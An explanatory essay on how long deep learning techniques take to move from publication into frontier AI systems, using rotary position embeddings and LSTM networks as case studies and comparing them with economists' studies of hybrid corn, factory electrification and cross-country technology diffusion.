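# How long deep learning techniques take to get from publication to frontier AI systems

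## What an adoption lag is and how to date one

Deep learning builds artificial intelligence systems from neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The strongest of these systems combine dozens of techniques that researchers published separately. Some techniques reached them within months of publication, and others took decades. Google announced a language model with rotary position embeddings, a method of encoding word order, one year after the paper that introduced them. The artificial neuron took much longer. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Brooks dates the first computational model of a neuron to 1943 and the form still used in networks to 1960. He dates the victory of neural networks over older image-labelling methods to 2012.

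Researchers spent most of those sixty-nine years on invention. After 1960 they still had to come up with convolutional networks, which recognise an object anywhere in an image, and a workable way to train them. Brooks counts about twenty years between those working parts and 2012. Only that last period looks like an adoption lag, which is the time between finishing an idea and using it at full strength.

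### Networks, training and frontier systems

A neural network passes its input, a list of numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer typically multiplies the numbers by a table of adjustable values, called parameters, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Training sets the parameters. The network makes a prediction, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong it was. Calculus is then used to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would raise the loss. An optimizer moves each parameter slightly in the opposite direction. Training a large model repeats these steps hundreds of thousands of times.

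A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Developers call this stage the pretraining run. It occupies hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a lab that wants to change the network's structure partway through generally has to wait for the next run.

Nearly all language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Earlier recurrent networks read text one token at a time. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that self-attention in a transformer lets each token draw information directly from other tokens, so training can process a whole passage in parallel. The network computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how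 much the first token draws from the other's value.

Researchers test whether a component helps by running an ablation. They train a model with the component and again without it, or with a substitute, keep everything else the same, and compare the losses. The result can change with scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes experiments that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with computing power at a budget of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A lab about to train a huge model therefore can't be sure that a component that helped a small model will also help the huge one.

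A frontier system is a model that, at its release, is among the most capable or among the largest by training compute. Studies differ in which criterion they use. In a study of training times, Epoch AI counted the five largest language models by compute at the time of publication. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate language models, used the publicly available model with the highest score on a capability index. A small, efficient model can meet the capability criterion but not the compute one, as one model in the example below does.

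### The lag and its stages

The definition is a subtraction:

$$L = t_{\text{use}} - t_{\text{pub}}$$

Here $t_{\text{pub}}$ is the date of the first public description, and $t_{\text{use}}$ is the date on which use in frontier systems reaches a stated level. That level can be first use, when the first frontier system contains the technique, or mainstream use, when most new frontier systems contain it. The lag is the calendar time since publication, so it excludes the years of thought that led to the paper.

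The first part of the lag is diffusion, the time it takes for people who could use the technique to hear of it and take it seriously. The next is verification, in which a lab tests whether the gain is real in its own setup and at its own scale. Frontier labs may be stricter here than others. Epoch AI suggests that they might stick to proven recipes because a failure costs more when the training run is many times larger. Integration is the engineering that makes the technique work with a lab's code, hardware and other techniques. The last part is the run wait, the time between finishing this work and the start of the next large training run.

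Some techniques offer little benefit until an enabling condition is met. Transformers run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and multi-query attention (2019) saves memory by having the heads share keys and values. Its early tests showed little benefit because they used small models, in which memory was not a major constraint. Epoch AI notes that it became a crucial optimization as models grew, and Google's PaLM includes it. Large models were the enabling condition, so a lab that adopted the technique as soon as the paper came out would have gained little.

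These stages can overlap. Engineers can write production code while test runs are still going, and both can happen while everyone waits for the next pretraining run. If the stages leave no gaps, the lag is at least as long as the longest stage and at most as long as their sum. Shortening one stage therefore may not shorten the lag. If verification takes three months and the next run starts in six, cutting verification to a week doesn't bring the technique into use any sooner, because it still has to wait for the run. If the next run starts in one month, the same cut gets the technique into that run instead of the following one.

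### Rotary position embeddings: two months, twelve or twenty-two

Self-attention on its own ignores word order. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) shows that reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Transformers therefore need some extra signal for position. The original design added a position-dependent vector to each token, and OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 learned a separate vector for every position.

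Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) rotate the queries and keys instead. Take two coordinates of a query $q$ at position $m$ and of a key $k$ at position $n$, and turn them by the angles $m\theta$ and $n\theta$. With $R$ for rotation, their dot product becomes

$$(R(m\theta)\,q)^\top (R(n\theta)\,k) = q^\top R((n-m)\theta)\,k.$$

The score now depends only on the distance $n-m$ between the two tokens, so moving both a hundred places along doesn't change it. A real model divides each vector into many pairs of coordinates and gives each pair its own $\theta$, so that fast rotations separate neighbouring words and slow ones track longer distances. RoPE is a learning change, meaning that it alters what the model learns, so checking its value requires training a model.

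Jianlin Su worked out RoPE in Chinese-language blog posts early in 2021. The preprint, *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021), followed on 20 April. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective then trying to reproduce GPT-3, had already found the blog posts, which its write-up lists as accessed on 18 April. Its members were wary because few of the many published improvements to the transformer had held up across codebases and tasks, so they ran their own comparison. On models of about 125 million parameters, the final loss was 2.809 with learned positions, 2.801 with the relative scheme from Google's T5 model, and 2.759 with RoPE. At about 1.4 billion parameters, the figures were 2.240, 2.223 and 2.173. The gains at the two sizes aren't exactly comparable because the runs used different data and code, but RoPE's advantage did not appear to shrink with size. The larger model also learned about 30%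 faster with RoPE than with learned positions, though RoPE added 1 to 3% to the running time.

EleutherAI then used RoPE in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (InfoQ, 2021) reports that training took about five weeks. *Import AI 253* (Clark, 2021) linked to the finished model on 14 June, so the run must have begun by about 10 May, within three weeks of the preprint. Diffusion, verification, integration and run wait together took less time than training.

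That lag is just under two months, which is probably close to the minimum for a model of this size. But GPT-J was not a frontier system. EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, the model's data sheet, lists its training compute as 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about a twentieth of the figure for GPT-3, which was a year older.

PaLM was a frontier system by any definition. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of the field, dates it to April 2022 and lists it as having 540 billion parameters, 780 billion training tokens, and RoPE. Training it took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, eight times as many as GPT-3, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The lag from RoPE's publication to its first use in a frontier system is therefore twelve months, as far as the public record shows.

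Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, twenty-two months after the preprint. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, was competitive with PaLM. By the same rule of thumb, it used less than a quarter of PaLM's compute, so it counts as a frontier model more for its capability than its size.

| Model with RoPE | Public by | Months after the preprint | Training compute (operations) |
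|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 2 | 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 12 | about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | February 2023 | 22 | about 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

The twenty-two months don't show that Meta was slow to believe in RoPE. The training data include copies of Wikipedia from June to August 2022, so the run can hardly have started before that summer, and the largest model needed only about 21 days. By that summer, others had done much of the verification. Touvron and colleagues name the source of each borrowed component, and for rotary embeddings they credit GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's model family, rather than PaLM. EleutherAI had later built *GPT NeoX 20B*, whose developers kept RoPE because it had worked well for them before. We can't tell from the credit what Meta tested in-house, but it suggests that a small group's quick trial shortened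 the work for a much larger one.

The measured lag therefore depends on which adopter is chosen. GPT-J shows how fast a motivated team could move, PaLM marks the first known frontier use, and LLaMA marks when one company next released a suitable model. Adopters outside language modelling give another date. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* appeared in July 2021, less than three months after the preprint.

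Mainstream use is harder to date. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes RoPE as widely adopted and gives PaLM and LLaMA as examples. Li finds that open GPT-type models clearly concentrated on RoPE after 2022 but never converged on it completely. Adoption can also reverse. Kimi K3, a 2026 model, omits explicit position encoding and relies on another part of its attention design to keep track of token order.

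### Where the dates go wrong

The start date depends on which version of the work is counted. Counting from Su's blog posts would lengthen every lag in the table. Counting from the latest revision of the preprint, November 2023, would make all three lags negative, an absurd result that a database storing only the most recent version would produce. The first public description is the sensible starting point, whatever its language or site. When several groups arrived at slightly different forms of a technique, people can reasonably disagree about which description came first.

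The end date is also uncertain, because a model may be published well after it was trained. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and an older relative position scheme, eight months after the RoPE preprint. DeepMind had trained Gopher long before publishing it, so the older scheme doesn't show that DeepMind decided against RoPE.

Indirect signs of adoption can be even less accurate. *Citations Are Late* (2026) tracks how transformers displaced recurrent networks in language-processing papers. The recurrent share fell from 43% in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while the transformer share rose from zero to 47%. A citation index that needs five years of later papers could not register the 2017 turning point until 2022. A measure based on the text of the papers gave its signal in early 2016, more than a year before the transformer paper appeared,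 so it presumably detected the peak of confidence in recurrent networks rather than the adoption of anything new. Neither date shows when a frontier lab switched to transformers.

The average lag also depends on which techniques are in the sample. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations by looking at what went into two models, LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-V3. That suits Barnett's purpose, which was to estimate the compute needed to develop the innovations. But the average lag in this sample would measure only how long successful techniques took to be adopted, and would leave out every technique that no one picked up, for which $t_{\text{use}}$ doesn't exist.

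Recent techniques raise a related difficulty, which statisticians call censoring. A technique published in January 2025 that has reached a frontier system by December 2026 has a lag of under two years. Techniques from the same month that haven't been adopted yet have no lag to measure, though some may eventually take five years. Averaging only the completed cases therefore makes adoption appear to be speeding up even if it isn't. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026), a study of how scientists take up language models, deals with a similar problem by requiring at least three years of observed adoption for each model. This excludes the newest models, which are often the ones people most want to know about.

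Secrecy affects nearly every date after 2022. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's position encoding, and Alibaba has not disclosed that of Qwen3.8-Max. Li marks both as unpublished and warns against guessing from earlier models in the same series. Tan and colleagues, in their inventory of 59 model releases, likewise mark an architecture as undisclosed when they can't determine it from the documents. A technique's first known use may be later than its actual first use, so the measured lag is an upper bound. For example, an unpublished model may have used RoPE before PaLM did.

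The lag can also be negative, because a lab can release a model that uses its own technique before publishing the technique. If the model comes out in January and the paper the following January, $L$ is minus twelve months. DeepSeek described multi-head latent attention, its memory-saving form of attention, in the same 2024 report that introduced the model containing it, so the recorded lag is zero even though its engineers must have had a working version well before. Every other lab's lag is measured from that report. Averaging DeepSeek's lag with theirs would make adoption look faster than it was for labs that had to learn of the technique by reading about it.

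## How long earlier technologies took to spread, as economists measured it from 1957 on

Economists' estimates of the average adoption lag for earlier technologies range from about seven years to more than forty, whereas rotary embeddings took twelve months to reach a frontier system. But the studies differ widely in what they count as the start and end of the lag. Economists have also tested four explanations for the delay, which can all hold at once: people learn of a technique only through contact with those who use it, the gain is too small to justify the trouble, the technique pays off only after other investments, or the old equipment still works.

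### Hybrid corn and the logistic curve

The literature begins with corn. Crossing weak inbred lines of the plant can give a hybrid that yields more than ordinary varieties. Iowa's farmers planted 6% of their corn acreage with hybrid seed in 1935 and 90% in 1940, while parts of Alabama did not reach 10% until after 1948. To explain such differences, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, took the yearly shares for 31 states and 132 districts within them, and fitted a logistic curve to each:

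$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of acreage under hybrid seed in year $t$, $K$ is the ceiling that the share approaches, $b$ is the speed, and $a$ slides the whole curve earlier or later. The curve grows at the rate

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = bP\left(1-\frac{P}{K}\right),$$

so it climbs slowly while users are few, fastest at half the ceiling, and slowly again near the top. It never quite touches zero, which means it has no natural starting point. Griliches chose the date when $P$ reaches a tenth of $K$. At that point $a+bt$ equals $\ln(1/9)$, or about −2.2, and at nine tenths of the ceiling it equals +2.2. The climb from one to the other therefore takes $4.4/b$ years.

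His estimates for two states show what the three numbers can do. The last two rows of the table follow from the first three.

| | Iowa | Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Start (10% of the ceiling) | 1935.7 | 1947.8 |
| Speed, $b$ | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Ceiling, $K$ | 100% | 80% |
| Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Date of 90% of the ceiling | 1940.0 | 1956.5 |

The Iowa curve reaches 90% at the start of 1940, in line with the recorded share for that year. Alabama reaches the same point on its own curve 16.5 years later. The later start accounts for 12.2 of those years and slower uptake for the other 4.3.

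Griliches attributed late starts to supply. A hybrid has to suit the local growing season, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and he described hybrid corn as "an invention of a method of inventing". Good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s, partly because seed companies went first to the areas with the densest market. He also looked up the first year in which hybrids clearly beat the old varieties in each area's official yield tests. Those dates were about two years earlier than his 10% dates and ranked the areas in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). Most of Alabama's delay came before farmers there could buy a good hybrid.

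The geneticist G. H. Shull had proposed crossing inbred lines of corn in 1908, but the seed was too expensive to produce until Donald Jones suggested a double cross ten years later, in 1918. Iowa's lag is therefore about 28 years measured from Shull's proposal and 18 from Jones's.

Griliches attributed the speed of uptake to profit. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, so a field that had given 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10, while a field that had given 20 gained only 3 to 4. Farmers switched faster where yields were high and where each farm grew more corn. A bigger gain is a stronger incentive, and it is also easier to detect, because yields vary from field to field for many reasons and a larger difference takes fewer trials to distinguish from that variation. Farmers did run trials, and almost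 none planted all their corn land with hybrids the first time.

Sociologists had studied which farmers adopted hybrid corn first, and had pointed to personality, education and social surroundings. Griliches found that some of these variables, such as indexes of living standards, did not explain the differences between states. He conceded that the economic and sociological explanations are hard to separate, because poor farmers usually had poor corn land. His best evidence for the economic explanation was the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers adopted slowly although they were not especially poor.

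An S-shaped adoption curve doesn't by itself show why a technology spread. If people adopt only after meeting a user, new adoptions are proportional to the number of users times the number of non-users, which is the logistic growth equation. Economists call this an epidemic model. In a rank model, a similar curve can appear without any contact if some adopters stand to gain much more than others and the cost falls steadily. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) review both families of models in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*. Griliches treated the curve as a way of summarizing data, a little more sophisticated than an average.

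### Firms as adopters

In 1961 Mansfield used a similar method to track how fast firms in coal, iron and steel, brewing and railroads adopted twelve innovations, including the diesel locomotive and the continuous mining machine. Most of these required expensive new equipment, whereas a farmer could try a bag of seed. The logistic curve again fitted well. According to Griliches, who cites an early version of the work, the relative profit from the innovation and the size of the initial investment accounted for most of the variation in speed.

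That study counts from the first firm's use of the innovation. To measure the time from academic research to the market, Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, surveyed research executives at 76 major American firms in seven manufacturing industries. They estimated that 11% of their new products and 9% of their new processes from 1975 to 1985 would have come at least a year later without recent academic research. These innovations reached the market an average of about seven years after the research finding.

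Two of Mansfield's rules shorten that figure. If an innovation depended on several findings, he counted from the last one, which excludes the time between the earlier findings and the last. By that rule, the lag for hybrid corn is counted from 1918. He also counted only research from the fifteen years before each innovation, which excludes any longer lag. The second rule may make little difference, since an earlier study of innovations from 1953 to 1973 had no such limit and found an average lag of 7.2 years.

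Large firms were slower. Mansfield's regression for the average lag at a firm, in years, is

$$D = 5.72 + 0.38\,S + 5.68\,M,$$

where $S$ is annual sales in billions of 1985 dollars and $M$ is 1 for metals firms and 0 for all others. Outside metals, it predicts 6.1 years for a firm with sales of $1 billion and 9.5 years for one with $10 billion. The equation explains only 30% of the variation, so it is a poor guide to any single firm. Still, it gives no support to the idea that more resources mean faster adoption.

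A technology takes longer to affect productivity than to reach its first sale. Economists usually cite Adams (1990), *Fundamental stocks of knowledge and productivity growth*, which used American data from 1949 to 1983, for a lag of about twenty years between academic research and industrial productivity. Much further invention can take place during such a lag. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) traced citations between American patents and research papers and found that a connected patent and paper were typically two to four citations apart.

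How long computers took to spread depends on the end date chosen. *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?* compares the mainframes that American users had between 1968 and 1983 with the best available at the time. The average machine trailed the best by six to seven years at most, so slow purchasing can't explain why the economic benefits took so long to appear. *Computers and Science (2026)* looks at expert users, covering 2,200 installations at research-intensive American universities from 1950 to 1971. Computers appeared in a university's papers immediately after it installed one, but a decade later they appeared in only about 10% of its publications.

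### Why factories kept their steam engines

Factory electrification is the standard example of a technology that spread slowly because old equipment had to wear out first. Steam engines drove a factory's machines through a system of shafts and belts. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how electric motors on individual machines replaced that system between 1880 and 1930. At first, many owners swapped the steam engine for electric power and left the shafts in place. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* notes that the usual measures of diffusion for electric lighting and motors did not pass 50% until the 1920s. It quotes the economic historian Paul David, who argued in 1990 that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable.

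A made-up example shows why an owner could sensibly refuse a better technology. Suppose an old plant costs 100 a year to run, while a new one costs 80 to run plus 30 a year to pay for the building and machines. The owner has already paid for the old plant, so keeping it costs 100 a year and replacing it costs 110. Once the old plant wears out, another of the same kind would cost 130 a year, including 30 for construction. The owner then switches to the new technology, even though it hasn't improved and the owner has learned nothing new about it.

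Electrification also needed complementary investment. Devine considers the energy it saved less important than the extra output that factories got from the same capital and labour. According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly after the First World War as firms adopted a new kind of factory built around electric power. A lag measured to the first motor in a factory would therefore be decades shorter than one measured to the point when most of the benefit had arrived.

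### Forty-five years, for the average country

The longest average delays come from comparisons between countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention.

No archive lists the date on which each country adopted the steamship, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the shape of the usage data. In their model, the logarithm of usage contains a term proportional to $\ln(t-T)$, where $T$ is the adoption date. The slope of that term is proportional to $1/(t-T)$, so it is steep just after adoption and flattens with time. If two countries are otherwise alike, the one with the steeper curve at a given date must have started later. For steam and motor ships, which they date from an American patent of 1788, their October 2008 draft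 gives inferred adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito abandoned the logistic curve because it describes the share of possible users who have adopted a technology, whereas their data also reflect how heavily each user uses it. Their paper, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that usage measured this way does not follow a logistic path.

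Inferring dates from curvature is error-prone. In the draft, only 836 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology gave usable estimates, with a mean lag of 47 years and a median of 35. Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of all combinations because their estimates implied adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented. That filter removes large errors in one direction and probably raises the average a little. Still, later studies with the same general approach reached similar figures. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) reports 42 years for 25 technologies, and Fink and colleagues found 41 years for 31 technologies.

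Newer technologies spread faster in all of these studies. In the 2008 draft, the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Part of this acceleration must come from the cut-off in the data. Fink and colleagues date 4G mobile networks to 2009 and their data end in 2023, so they can't record a 4G lag of more than fourteen years, while the lag for steamships can reach two centuries. But the cut-off can't explain all of the acceleration, because Comin and Hobijn found nearly the same trend among technologies invented before 1950.

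The averages also hide a difference between the first countries to adopt and the last. These are some of the lags that Fink and colleagues estimated, in years:

| Technology | Invented | Mean lag | Fastest tenth of countries, at most | Slowest tenth, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 1 | 92 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 | 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 | 66 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 17 |
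| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 36 | 38 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 | 4 |

The quickest countries adopted the telephone about as fast as the internet, but among the slowest the lag fell from 92 years for the telephone to 9 for the internet. Individual estimates may be unreliable (a lag of −1 is an estimation error), but a regression on all the technologies shows a similar pattern. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag shrank by 1.2% in developing economies and by 0.7% in advanced ones. Recent inventions can still take decades to spread. Electric cars, for example, long lacked good enough batteries, charging stations and buyers.

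### Frontier labs as adopters

Some of these delays have close counterparts in machine learning. Labs try techniques on small models, much as Iowa's farmers used part of a field, and they face the same statistical problem. Training runs vary at random, and the number needed to detect a gain grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so a gain one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many runs to confirm with the same confidence.

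Adoption also depends on when what is already in use gets replaced. A lab won't discard a finished model to gain a few percent, just as a factory owner wouldn't scrap a working plant, so a new technique isn't used until the next large training run. That delay should be much shorter than for factories, because a factory can last for decades and a frontier model is obsolete within a few years.

Profitability matters in almost the same way for AI training. A technique that saves 5% of training compute is worth $50,000 on a $1 million run and $5 million on a $100 million run, much as the same percentage gain in yield was worth more on better land. By this reasoning, the biggest labs should adopt first. But rotary embeddings spread from a volunteer group to Google and then Meta, perhaps because a failed run costs a big lab more. This single case fits Mansfield's finding about large firms better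 than Griliches's finding about rich farmland.

Code takes almost no effort to copy, but the need to adapt it can still delay its adoption. The ease of copying is the strongest objection to the comparison with corn, because seed has to be bred, multiplied and shipped, and the late start accounted for about three quarters of the gap between the states. But Alabama's farmers had to wait for a hybrid that grew well in Alabama, and seed from Iowa wouldn't have met that need. Similarly, a lab can download another group's code within minutes and then find that the gain disappears in its own setup, which is why EleutherAI distrusted published improvements to the transformer.

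Frontier labs are also few, and their researchers are experts who read the same papers, and many know one another. This weakens the explanation based on contact. The small number of labs also makes the logistic curve nearly useless for measuring adoption, because with ten labs adoption moves in jumps of 10%, and a curve with three parameters can fit almost any such series. Confidence in a technique may still spread by contact, since thousands of people can read a paper on the day it appears without believing its results. Meta's credit to EleutherAI for rotary embeddings suggests that people find another group's working model more convincing than the original paper.

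The 45-year average is the wrong benchmark for frontier labs because it mostly reflects when steamships, telephones and power stations reached countries that lacked the money or infrastructure for them, and no frontier lab is in that position. The fastest tenth of countries would be a fairer comparison, but even within that group, the longest lag in Fink and colleagues' estimates ranges from a year or less for some technologies to 62 years for tractors.

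Mansfield's 1961 study is the closest match to adoption by a frontier lab, because it covers large firms that each had to decide whether to follow a rival in using a technique that already worked elsewhere. It leaves out the time before the first firm used the technique. The 1991 survey is a better match for that period because it covers the time from a research finding to a first commercial product. However, its seven years include the development of whole drugs and machines, and a new position encoding requires no comparable work.

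If Mansfield's two quantities also determine how fast deep learning techniques spread, the year of publication should matter less than the size of the gain and the cost of trying the technique. A faster way of computing the same result should spread quickly, because a lab can check it without training a new model. Labs should be slower to adopt a design that requires them to rebuild their training code, even if everyone has read the paper.

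## LSTM networks: from a 1997 paper to phones and translation by 2016

Long short-term memory (LSTM), a design for recurrent networks, appeared in a journal in 1997. In 2015 Google announced that it was using LSTM for voicemail transcription and phone voice search, and in 2016 it announced the same for Google Translate. These were among the most capable speech and translation systems of their time, so they count as frontier systems even though they predate large language models. The lag from publication to 2015 is 18 years, the same as for hybrid corn in Iowa when counted from Jones's double cross. In both cases, people adopted an improved version of the original invention.

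### Vanishing gradients

A recurrent network carries a state from each step of a sequence to the next. In the simplest case the state is a single number:

$$h_t = \sigma(w\,h_{t-1} + u\,x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $w$ and $u$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Learning that an early input matters for a late output requires the gradient of the late state with respect to the early state. That gradient is a product with one factor per step. Each factor is $w$ times the slope of $\sigma$, and that slope never exceeds 0.25.

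With $w = 2$, each factor is at most 0.5. The gradient shrinks to a thousandth or less of its original size after 10 steps, and to at most $8 \times 10^{-31}$ after 100. An input from 100 steps back has practically no effect on the weight updates, so the network can't learn to use it. Factors above 1 make the gradient grow instead. At 1.1 per step, it grows about 14,000-fold in 100 steps and training becomes unstable.

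Hochreiter analysed this problem in a 1991 thesis. Starting with larger weights generally doesn't help, because they push the sigmoid towards its flat ends, where the slope falls faster than the weight rises.

### The LSTM cell, and the gate it lacked until 2000

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, added a memory cell $c_t$ that changes only by addition:

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t$$

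The candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content computed from the current input and the previous output. The input gate $i_t$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of it enters the cell. If training ignores the indirect paths through the gates, as it did in the 1997 paper, the gradient along the cell is now multiplied by exactly 1 at each step, so it stays the same over any number of steps.

This cell had no way to empty itself. If it gained 0.1 at every step of a long audio stream, it would hold 100 after a thousand steps, and the function that squashes its output would be stuck at its limit. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found that the original LSTM failed on benchmark tasks once the sequences ran on continuously, with no marked ends at which to reset the cell. It solved them easily after they added a forget gate, $f_t$. A layer of such cells computes

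$$\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1}) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1}) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1}) \\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1}) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers element by element, and each $W$ and $U$ is a table of learned weights. The layer first computes its three gates and the candidate. It then scales down the old cell contents by the forget gate, adds the gated candidate, and passes on as much of the result as the output gate $o_t$ allows.

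Suppose one cell records whether the subject of a sentence is plural. In "the keys to the old cabinet are missing", the input gate opens at "keys" and the cell stores a value. Over the next four words the input gate stays near 0 and the forget gate near 1, so the cell keeps the value. The output gate opens when the network has to predict the verb, and the forget gate drops towards 0 when the next sentence begins.

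The forget gate brings back some decay, since the gradient is now multiplied by $f_t$ at each step. But the network can learn to keep $f_t$ close to 1, and at 0.99 about 37% of the gradient remains after 100 steps. Google's translation system used LSTMs with forget gates. The lag to 2015 is 15 years from the forget-gate paper and 20 years from the 1995 technical report in which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber first described LSTM.

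### From toy problems to speech

The 1997 experiments used artificial data and tiny networks, the largest with 10,504 weights. In one task the network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence for 100 steps. Standard recurrent training never succeeded within five million training sequences, while LSTM succeeded in every trial after about 5,000. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also found that one published benchmark for long memory was so easy that guessing the weights at random solved it faster than LSTM did. They left speech and other real-world data to future work, so a speech engineer who read the paper had little basis for predicting a gain.

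Recurrent networks were also hard to train on speech because they needed a label for every instant, and transcripts don't mark when each sound begins and ends. Graves, Gomez and colleagues (2006) removed that requirement with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). At each time slice, the network outputs probabilities for every label and for a blank. A path takes one label or blank from each slice, and merging repeated labels and then deleting blanks turns it into a transcript. With three slices, five paths give "at" (*aat*, *att*, *a–t*, *–at* and *at–*, where "–" is a blank). Training raises the total probability of all five, so nobody has to mark the boundaries between sounds.

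LSTM networks trained with CTC won contests in connected handwriting recognition in 2009, but they had no clear lead over other systems in speech recognition. *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC* (2008) reports an error rate of 24.6% on TIMIT, a small standard set of recordings for recognising phonemes (the basic sounds of speech). The best rival system had an error rate of 24.4%, a difference within the noise.

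The breakthrough on TIMIT came five years later, when Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013), in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, stacked several LSTM layers so that each read the output of the one below. These are some of their results:

| Network | Layers | Weights (millions) | Phoneme error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent (tanh) | 3 | 3.7 | 37.6% |
| LSTM | 1 | 0.8 | 23.9% |
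| LSTM, wider layer | 1 | 3.8 | 23.0% |
| LSTM | 3 | 3.8 | 18.6% |
| LSTM | 5 | 6.8 | 18.4% |
| LSTM with a pretrained phoneme predictor | 3 | 4.3 | 17.7% |

The last figure was the best on record. Each result comes from a single run, so the smallest differences in the table mean little. The plain network also trained without the random weight noise that helped most of the others, because it failed to learn with noise. The lack of noise probably doesn't account for the nineteen-point gap between networks of the same depth and nearly the same size.

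### Google's phones and Google Translate

Google was already using neural networks for speech by then. *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (Vanhoucke, 2012) announced in August 2012 that Android's speech recognition used them. They were feedforward networks, which have no memory from one step to the next, and they replaced Gaussian mixture models, the statistical method that had been the industry standard for thirty years.

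Google began using LSTM to transcribe voicemail in July 2015. Danko (2015), in *Neon prescription... or rather, New transcription for Google Voice*, reported 49% fewer errors. LSTM doesn't account for all of that reduction, because the old system still used Gaussian mixtures. The team also rebuilt the language model using voicemails donated by users, according to Beaufays (2015) in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*.

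By September, LSTM networks trained with CTC were handling voice searches on Android and iOS. Most of the networks in the TIMIT experiments processed each recording in both directions, which wouldn't have worked for voice search because a phone has to respond while its owner is still speaking. Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015) report in *Google voice search* that they trained one-directional models "after many iterations". These models had learned to delay their output by about 300 milliseconds to use more of the signal, so the team retrained them to respond sooner.

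Beaufays dates LSTM's first launch on Android to May 2012, but this is probably an error. Sak and colleagues write that feedforward networks came first, in 2012, and LSTM later. In 2013, Graves, Mohamed and Hinton still wrote that LSTM had made little impact on speech recognition.

In 2014, researchers at Google published a sequence-to-sequence model for translation, in which one LSTM network reads a sentence into its internal state and another writes the translation from that state. According to a conference talk by Google (2017), the method needed custom software and very long training, and it broke down on long sentences. Attention, also published in 2014, fixed the problem with long sentences by giving the second network access to the first network's state at every word of the original sentence.

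The older phrase-based method still produced better translations. On a standard English–French test, it scored 37.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while a single six-layer LSTM model scored 31.5. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) raised the LSTM score to 38.95 in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. They used eight layers in both the encoder and the decoder, added residual links so that a network this deep could be trained, and split rare words into common fragments, a method Google had developed for Japanese and Korean speech recognition.

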